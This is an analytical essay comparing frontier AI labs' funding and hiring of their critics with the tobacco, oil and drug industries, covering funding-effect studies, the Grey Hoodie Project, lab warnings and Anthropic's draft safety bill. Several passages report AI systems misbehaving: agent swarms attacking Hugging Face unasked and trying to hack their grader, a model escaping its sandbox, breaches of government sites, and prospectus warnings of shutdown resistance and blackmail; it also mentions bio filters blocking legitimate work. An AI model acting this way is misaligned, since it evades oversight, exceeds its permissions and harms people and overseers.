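# How frontier AI labs differ from tobacco, oil and drug companies as funders of their critics

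## How tobacco, oil and drug companies funded their critics

Companies whose products may harm people have often paid for research into that harm. American cigarette makers set up a joint research fund in 1954, oil companies give money to university energy and climate programmes, and drug companies run or pay for many of the trials that decide whether doctors trust their drugs. Here, a sponsor is a company that pays for work that could produce findings damaging to it. A critic is anyone whose work could publicly count against the company, whether a scientist with a grant, an employee, an outside tester or a campaigner. Medical researchers have found that sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than unsponsored ones do, a tendency known as the funding effect.

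The same worry now applies to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs also pay, hire and supply people who study the dangers of their products. How much we can predict about the labs from the record of tobacco, oil and drug companies depends on exactly what those companies did, because "industry funding" covers anything from a grant without conditions to a study the company wrote itself.

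### What each industry did

On 4 January 1954, a group of cigarette makers and tobacco trade associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers. Recent experiments on mice had drawn wide publicity to a link between smoking and lung cancer. The advertisement, TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), publicly launched the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Its signatories said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products did not harm health. They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of national standing and advised by a board with no interest in the cigarette business.

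According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, persuaded the tobacco companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They planned to keep a controversy alive by paying for research and amplifying scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the campaign depended on creating financial ties between the industry and academics.

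The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and by 1986 it claimed more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), who compare this history with the technology industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that the money paid for a good deal of sound research. But most of it went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. In a 1989 survey of the Council's grantees, one in six said their research had something to do with understanding smoking and health. The grants were still useful to the companies. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had accepted them. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*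 recounts how a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council. Historians learned much of what they know about its purposes from whistleblowers and from documents that came out in lawsuits.

Oil companies' best-documented funding of critics went to universities, although the documentation is thin. A search for everything published in English on the subject between 2003 and 2023 found 14 peer-reviewed papers and 21 reports by civil society groups, according to a review in the journal *WIREs Climate Change* that the news site Common Dreams covered in September 2024. In one case from the review, BP gave Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative between $2.1 million and $2.6 million from 2012 to 2017. A public relations firm working with BP described the partnership in an internal memo as a way of "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". Another case is a 2011 study from the Energy Initiative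 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by researchers with ties to the industry, which helped persuade policymakers that natural gas was a useful "bridge" fuel. Its lead author, Ernest Moniz, became US energy secretary two years later.

The total sums are larger. *A Billion Little Lies* (2026), a release by the climate campaign coalition CAAD about a study in *Climatic Change*, puts the fossil fuel industry's payments to universities since 2010 at more than $1 billion. Three of the 39 British and American university policies in that study mention the industry by name. The total is a measure of how exposed universities are, not of whether the money changed any result. For oil, the evidence that it did consists mostly of cases and memos.

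Drug companies differ in that they often have no outside critic to pay, because they do the research themselves. Sismondo (2021) writes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, "Funding is rarely just funding." Roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for hire, which leaves at most 25 to 30 per cent for grants to independent researchers. In what Sismondo calls ghost-management, company statisticians typically analyse the data and ghostwriters draft the article, while the academics whose names appear on it have little chance to contribute.

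Companies also control the data in some of the most prominent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. In 123 of them only company analysts handled the statistics, and only five made their data available to others. Even when academics take part, contracts may restrict them. Devji and Busse (2017) say in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* that publication agreements that constrain academic authors' independence are common.

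### Four channels of influence

Sponsors' money can influence research at four points: the choice of questions, the choice of researchers, publication, and the wording of results. A rule that blocks influence at one point may leave the others open. For example, a guarantee that scientists may publish whatever they find does not affect which studies get funded.

The Council for Tobacco Research heavily influenced which questions scientists studied. It steered money towards the basic biology of cancer and other suspected causes of lung disease, including keeping pet birds. The resulting papers could be useful to the companies without containing any errors. Drug companies exert the same influence through trial design. They choose which rival treatment their drug will face and at what dose, which patients take part, how long the trial runs, and whether success means longer life or a change in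 a laboratory measure used as a substitute. Sismondo reports that Merck used most of these techniques to improve the results of one or another of its published trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Jennie Stephens, a co-author of the 2024 review of oil industry funding, complained that universities do very little research on how to phase out fossil fuels, and said industry money was part of the explanation. She may be right, though nobody can observe what the same departments would have studied without that money.

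A sponsor can also influence research by choosing which scientists to support, without changing the questions they study. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, circulated a memo that recommended "cooperative relationships" with all major scientists whose research supported its position. Through its Whitecoat Project, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no earlier connection to tobacco who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. When the cigarette companies chose the first scientific advisory board for their research committee in the 1950s, they appointed nobody known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. A scientist picked in this way may report what she would have reported anyway. The distortion comes from the extra staff, papers and invitations that the money brings her, which a colleague whose methods suit the sponsor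 less goes without. Industrial selection is the bias that arises when a sponsor supports researchers whose methods already favour it, without changing anyone's findings.

The drug industry has left the clearest record of influence through publication. Drug companies submit their trials to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, so the regulators' files include trials that never appeared in a journal. Sismondo recounts that researchers who compared these files with the journals for antidepressants found that trials with positive results were much more likely to be published, some of them several times in different combinations. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than the full set of trials suggested. The researchers could make this comparison because regulators had a record of the companies' trials. No outside body had a similar record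 of tobacco companies' research, and their own findings against smoking often stayed within the companies.

The last channel of company influence is the wording of a paper's conclusions. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces one article through its drafts. Philip Morris feared that evidence of harm to children would create an emotional case for smoke-free homes and public places, so a Swiss subsidiary sought "independent" consultants. One of them, Peter Lee, wrote a review of smoking and sudden infant death. Company executives commented on the first draft, and the conclusions about secondhand smoke changed between that draft and the published version, although the literature under review stayed the same. In the drug industry, documents from litigation against Forest Laboratories over the antidepressant citalopram showed that company employees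 had published conclusions about efficacy and safety that the trial data could not support.

### How large the funding effect is

Cases like these come from the worst files that lawyers and historians could find. To learn whether sponsorship matters in ordinary studies, researchers collect every study on a topic, sort them by who paid, and compare the conclusions.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 articles from 1980 to 1995 that reviewed existing studies of passive smoking. Two trained assessors scored each review for quality without knowing the hypotheses or which articles they were rating. They and either Barnes or Bero also classified the reviews' conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted a review's author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or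 participated in activities it sponsored.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with industry affiliations wrote 29 of those 39. When Barnes and Bero controlled for review quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor still associated with a "not harmful" conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

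An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group (the cases where it happens over the cases where it does not) by the odds in another. A risk ratio divides the percentages. The two can differ widely on the same data, as they do for the 409 prominent drug trials. Where industry alone paid, 279 trials favoured the sponsor's treatment and 24 did not, which gives odds of about 11.6 to 1. Where industry shared the cost with others, the figures were 85 and 21, or about 4 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 2.9, but the risk ratio, 92% over 80%, is only about 1.15. So 88.4 does not mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. The interval is also wide, so the exact figure deserves little weight, though even the lower end, 16.4, is very large.

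All the reviewers in the study could read the same published research, so different experiments by affiliated authors cannot explain the gap. But the study cannot show whether the industry changed some reviewers' minds or sought out people who already doubted the harm, because the odds ratio would look the same in either case.

The standard measurement for drugs and medical devices is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, again including Bero, for Cochrane, a body that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers, each of which compared studies sponsored by a manufacturer with studies that had other backers. Sismondo says the papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results more often, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured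 a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). For results on harms, the estimate rested on four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a difference in either direction or none. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

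These effects are far smaller than those in the passive smoking study, and harder to spot. Lundh and colleagues looked for the usual signs of a weak trial, such as poor methods for assigning patients at random or losing track of patients, and found no difference between sponsored and independent studies. The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). They concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checklists do not detect.

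Sismondo goes further and says that one can only conclude that industry funding biases trial outcomes. That seems a little hasty. A company may well prefer to pay for trials of products it already expects to succeed, so part of the 1.27 could be accurate reporting about better products. But better products don't easily explain another of Cochrane's findings, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). This looks like an effect of funding on wording, though the evidence is modest.

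### The claim that AI repeats the pattern

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, of Harvard Medical School, makes the best-known case that technology companies are doing to AI research what tobacco companies did to medicine. Its title alludes to the Whitecoat Project. The brothers identified four aims of research funding from the literature on tobacco and compared the conduct of large technology companies with each.

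| Aim | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Grants from the Council for Tobacco Research, later shown to jurors | The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society |
| Influence events and decisions at universities | Imperial Tobacco withheld money from a Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges against a shop that sold tobacco to a minor | At least two such companies in the top tier of sponsors at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year from 2015 |
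| Influence what individual scientists study | Refusal of proposals that took smoking to be dangerous | Leaked Google documents telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
| Find receptive academics | The Whitecoat Project | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, taking advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should fund |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Google's instruction went to its own employees, and Abdalla and Abdalla can only suggest that grants to outside academics may go through similar clearance. The Partnership on AI row has some support from Access Now, a human rights group that left the partnership and said it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitude. In every row, internal documents show the tobacco companies' purpose, but such evidence is mostly missing for the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that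 the technology companies intend to distort research, since they could not prove it. They argue that money distorts a field through its incentives, whatever the funder intends. They also point out that Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed a watchdog's report on Google's academic funding because Oracle, a rival, had paid the watchdog.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, using websites and CVs to look for money from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Samsung, Uber and OpenAI. It counted 49 of the professors as ethics faculty because they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The sources of funding were unknown for 16 of them. Of the other 33, 19 (58 per cent, the paper's most quoted figure) had received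 a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The number rises to 32 if graduate funding and past employment, including internships, are counted.

Abdalla and Abdalla read the 58 per cent to mean that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". The count supports something weaker. One award many years ago is enough to qualify, and no amounts come into it. As a share of all 49 the figure is 39 per cent, and depending on how the 16 unknown cases fell it could lie anywhere between that and 71 per cent. Their own tables hold a more interesting comparison. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 out of 83 had taken money from the companies, which is also 58 per cent. On these numbers the companies funded people who wrote about ethics at the same rate as everyone else in AI, and that fits a general appetite for AI research at least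 as well as it fits an effort to win over critics. (It would still leave the critics dependent.)

The larger gap in Abdalla and Abdalla's survey is that it recorded who had taken money but did not compare their conclusions with those of people who had not. The paper therefore contains no estimate of a funding effect in AI. Barnes and Bero, by contrast, could link reviewers' affiliations to their conclusions.

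Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The brothers had expected resistance. They write that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research. Those readers trusted peer review to deal with it, although medicine had peer review too. The brothers also call the analogy imperfect, for good reasons. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. The damage an algorithm does is harder to point to than a death from smoking. And critical work is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets, so even a well-meaning academic has to accept a conflict of interest to do it.

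The last two of those concessions matter a good deal more for today's frontier labs than they did for the companies on the 2021 list, and the labs depart from the older sponsors in other ways as well. Five differences stand out:

- Frontier labs say in public that their own product could be dangerous, which the signatories of 1954 denied.
- They pay outside critics and employ others on their own staff at the same time, so the same person may move between the two.
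- They control access to the models, and a critic may therefore need a lab's permission to run a test at all, where a doctor studying lung cancer could find smokers without asking a cigarette company.
- Their staff and some donors hold their shares, so money that reaches a critic with no lab's name on it can still depend on what a lab is worth.
- The gravest harms are predictions so far, and nobody can check a sponsored finding about them against a count of the dead.

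## Companies that say their own product is dangerous

The cigarette makers who signed the 1954 advertisement gained from any doubt that smoking caused cancer. A company that has already said its product might kill people gains little from doubt about that danger. But it still has a large stake in other questions, such as who should build the product, how soon, whether anyone can make it safe, and which rules should apply. If such a company influences its critics, it is most likely to do so on these questions.

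### What a sponsor gains once it admits the harm

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicises evidence that its own product is dangerous, whereas Philip Morris feared comparable evidence that secondhand smoke hurt infants. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist said that someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Such a finding can help a lab, because it supports the view that careful companies should build these systems before careless ones do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that holding back from AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

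A lab has more at stake in whether the danger can be controlled than in whether it exists. Merck gained from rofecoxib trials whose design improved the drug's results. A frontier lab gains from research that ends in a workable safety method, even if the research begins by showing how badly a model can behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The company's case for existing would therefore suffer little from one more misbehaving model, but a lot from a persuasive argument that nobody will be able to control much more capable systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how Anthropic would find out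 if it were not.

Regulation is the third example. Philip Morris looked for scientists who would testify against limits on second-hand smoke. The leading AI labs now call for limits on AI, though each has a stake in which limits are adopted. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the rival proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. OpenAI wants the labs to agree on capability thresholds among themselves. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI's own figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Both companies accept that the technology is dangerous, but they disagree about who should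 control its development, and a great deal of money depends on the answer.

AI labs say their own product is dangerous, which changes where to look for a funding effect. Barnes and Bero could sort reviews of passive smoking into "harmful" and "not harmful". Sorting the work of lab-funded researchers the same way might put nearly all of them in the "harmful" column and make the labs look like exemplary sponsors. A critic who shows that a model can deceive its users probably has less to fear from a lab than a cancer researcher had from a cigarette company, but one who concludes that the lab should not build the next model may have just as much to fear.

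Not everyone who profits from AI admits its dangers as the labs do. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs depend on, called their fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. President Trump called them "a hoax". The labs could also have denied the dangers, and that would often have been easier politically.

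### What the labs have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed it, though it did not commit them to do anything.

Amodei's later warnings are more specific. In January 2026 he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick and sensible intervention, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face,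 a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, labs would admit outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. He wrote that none of this meant halting training, and that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be true, but it means he was asking for a slowdown on terms that would keep the leading labs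 ahead.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

The most formal admission is in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns in the filing that models could resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* notes that the company is describing advanced future systems and does not say that Claude behaves this way now.

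The prospectus is weaker evidence of concern than its language suggests. Companies that sell shares commonly disclose long lists of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News. They have a legal reason to, since investors who lose money can sue over a known danger that the company left out. The filing does show that Anthropic was willing to repeat its public warnings in a document where false statements are expensive, which no cigarette company would have done in 1954.

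### Sincerity, advantage, or both

Amodei says he believes his own warnings. He was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He argues that a careful company at the front of the field can start a "race to the top", in which recruits choose it for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then copy the practice. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a related belief at Anthropic in 2023, that leading on safety takes work on advanced models as well as theory. In 2025, critics accused Anthropic of safety theatre. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* records Amodei's reply that people could already verify some of the company's claims and that others would depend on the future.

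Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, fears that governments will let AI companies form a "safety cartel", in which the leaders write safety rules that also keep competitors out. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many of the views behind the companies' warnings are "very genuinely held", but he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable. They spend enormous sums, they are turning to public investors, and cheaper models are catching up. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Many of the open models are Chinese, and in July the two labs, otherwise fierce rivals, were both warning policymakers in Washington about them.

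Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the pacing campaign "very suspicious", but she too thinks the companies have "some safety concerns", along with "some commercial anxiety".

A cruder version treats the warnings as advertising. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, compares the dates of the warnings with those of Anthropic's share sale and model releases. Anthropic filed confidentially for the sale on 1 June 2026, and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI that builds AI. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new Claude model, and its sequel came eleven days after the shares began trading. The blogger admits he cannot prove that anyone planned the timing. It is poor evidence in any case, because in a year with so many model releases and financing steps, a warning on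 almost any date would have fallen close to one of them. Amodei had also been issuing warnings for years before the share sale.

Mowshowitz has a better reply to the advertising theory. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews with lab employees, most of them former, about their personal views on existential risk. Mowshowitz says the labs discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. If fear sold the product, he argues, the companies would not discourage the people best placed to spread it from talking, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign first.

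Mowshowitz set out to answer the claim that the labs want as much alarm as possible, and I find the argument against that claim convincing.

This point is weaker against von Thun. A company that wanted a particular set of rules would also prefer its chief executive to give the warning, because he can propose the company's own remedy with it, while a worried engineer might tell people to stop building. Employees have not been entirely silent either. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*.

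Von Thun and Loke both accept that the concern is sincere, so its sincerity cannot settle the argument about capture. People who honestly believe they are the safest builders will also believe that rules that keep them ahead are good for everyone.

### What the labs gave up, and what they kept

A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its essays if those actions are costly signals, meaning steps that would require too great a sacrifice if the company did not believe its own warnings. The labs took several such steps in 2026.

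In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said came at "a real competitive cost" (*ChatGPT Turns 4*, The Free Press Journal).

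OpenAI paused work on its best models in September, after its own systems had broken out. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the pause to a series of security breaches, including unauthorised access to government websites, and reports that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. Any company might stop work after such breaches, whatever it thought about extinction. Stopping is expensive for a company that depends on releases, but it may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, because the company was short of computing power and a training pause frees chips for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for OpenAI's Astra model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Nothing shows that the shortage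 motivated the pause.

In November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports a new rule that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to improve the capabilities of future models.

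Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", which gives some reason to believe that a delay happened, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is less credible. It exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. Its wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the details, he raised the slower speed to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

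Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

The best evidence of real sacrifice is older. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its mission, and Amodei answered with a list of his own, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full. According to Amodei, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, and offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence. He thinks this gave up a significant chunk of a lead of several months. He also says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. The size of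 these losses is Amodei's own estimate. Still, customers can see a restrictive filter and a late release for themselves, which they can't do with a postponed training run. (Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, so the delay was not all cost.)

Anthropic has, however, weakened its pledge to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to hold back models until it had safeguards to match their dangers. In the third version, published in February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. This was the second such retreat. In 2025 Obsolete had reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next danger level in the detail it had once promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Amodei defends the newer changes as necessary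 flexibility, and a lab that stops alone may indeed be overtaken. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. By removing it, Anthropic gave up the commitment that critics could most easily have held against it.

According to an early draft of the prospectus, reported by Hindustan Times, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. That is a small share for a company that thinks capability is outrunning safety, even though one week may not be typical and safety research may need fewer chips than training does.

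### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, five weeks after Amodei's first pacing essay, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger that could cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill barred all other federal agencies from suspending one.

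The main obstacle is the word "imminent" in the bill. Amodei's argument for pacing is that companies must act months before a danger arrives, and it would be hard to persuade a judge that a danger 6 to 12 months away is imminent. The billion-dollar threshold is less of an obstacle, because the damage Amodei fears from a rogue swarm is at least a hundred times that amount.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Critics said this would undo parts of SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

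Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He also suggested that Anthropic may have had an honest reason for keeping the bill's powers weak, since a president who disliked a particular lab could abuse strong ones. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

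Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text put existing proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request and left out ideas too new to draft, such as those on pacing. In the same reply, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised changes to the override of state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed.

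The bill doesn't fit the simplest version of regulatory capture, in which a big company buries start-ups in paperwork. The framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a well-funded challenger trying to catch up would face the same costs as Anthropic with less revenue to cover them. It is more telling that, in a document not meant for the public, Anthropic asked for weaker restrictions than its chief executive was calling for in public. The critics noticed within days, and the company made concessions. Both facts matter in judging how free those critics are.

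### An earlier sponsor that professed concern

Companies professed concern about their own products long before AI labs existed. The closest precedent dates from September 2017, when Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new non-profit called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. By then PMI openly accepted that smoking causes disease. It said it wanted to replace cigarettes with less harmful products, and it already sold one, a device called IQOS that heats tobacco without burning it.

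The foundation promised to speed up the end of smoking by funding research into quitting and safer alternatives, and to help tobacco farmers find other livelihoods. It was formally independent, with its own board and the freedom to choose its research and publish the results. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the international treaty on tobacco control while at the World Health Organization (WHO).

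None of this removed PMI's advantage. PMI was the foundation's only donor, and the foundation's mission gave a central place to the kind of product PMI was launching. Industrial selection was built into the foundation's purpose, so PMI could benefit from a larger field of research on alternatives to cigarettes without altering anyone's findings.

The WHO responded within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and it urged governments and the public health community not to either. It cited the conflict of interest and noted that PMI was still fighting measures known to reduce smoking. Early in 2018, the deans of more than a dozen American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take the foundation's money.

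The WHO compared PMI's professed goal with its lobbying, so it did not have to decide whether the company's executives meant what they said. The labs can be judged the same way, and for that comparison Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence than its essays or its prospectus. The result is less clear-cut than for PMI, because Anthropic has also lobbied for rules that bind it. It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

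Refusing the money was also easier for the deans than it would be for many critics of AI. Public health schools had other funders, and a safer substitute for cigarettes was only one of several ways to reduce smoking. There was already evidence that taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws worked. Nobody has proven measures for controlling an AI system more capable than its makers, and much of the research that might produce them takes place inside the labs.

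## Funding critics and employing them at the same time

A chemist in the 1960s could spend a whole career studying cigarette smoke without working for a cigarette company. A young researcher studying the safety of the newest AI models may take a lab's grant as a student, test models for a non-profit, and then join a lab's safety team. The jobs probably give labs more influence over their critics than the grants do, because the jobs pay far more and a lab can end them at short notice.

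### Grants and who awards them

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, offered $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Under *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could receive between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI publicised and administered the programme, but a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Futures, which would mean OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

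Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay into the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded. The fund dates from late 2023 and totals more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The forum itself announced the winners of a later round of grants, which reviewers chose from more than 100 proposals.

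The labs have less say in the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its funding has since grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the project. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees the choice of projects and that the first round paid for 60 of them in eight countries. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects without affecting which ones are chosen. This is arm's-length funding, in which a body that the sponsor does not control hands out the sponsor's money.

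OpenAI has given more to groups that mostly have nothing to do with AI safety. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* describes grants for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. More than 3,000 non-profits applied, outside advisers reviewed the applications, and OpenAI's board made the final decisions. Recipients may spend the money as they like. Some are journalism organisations, which may have to report on OpenAI.

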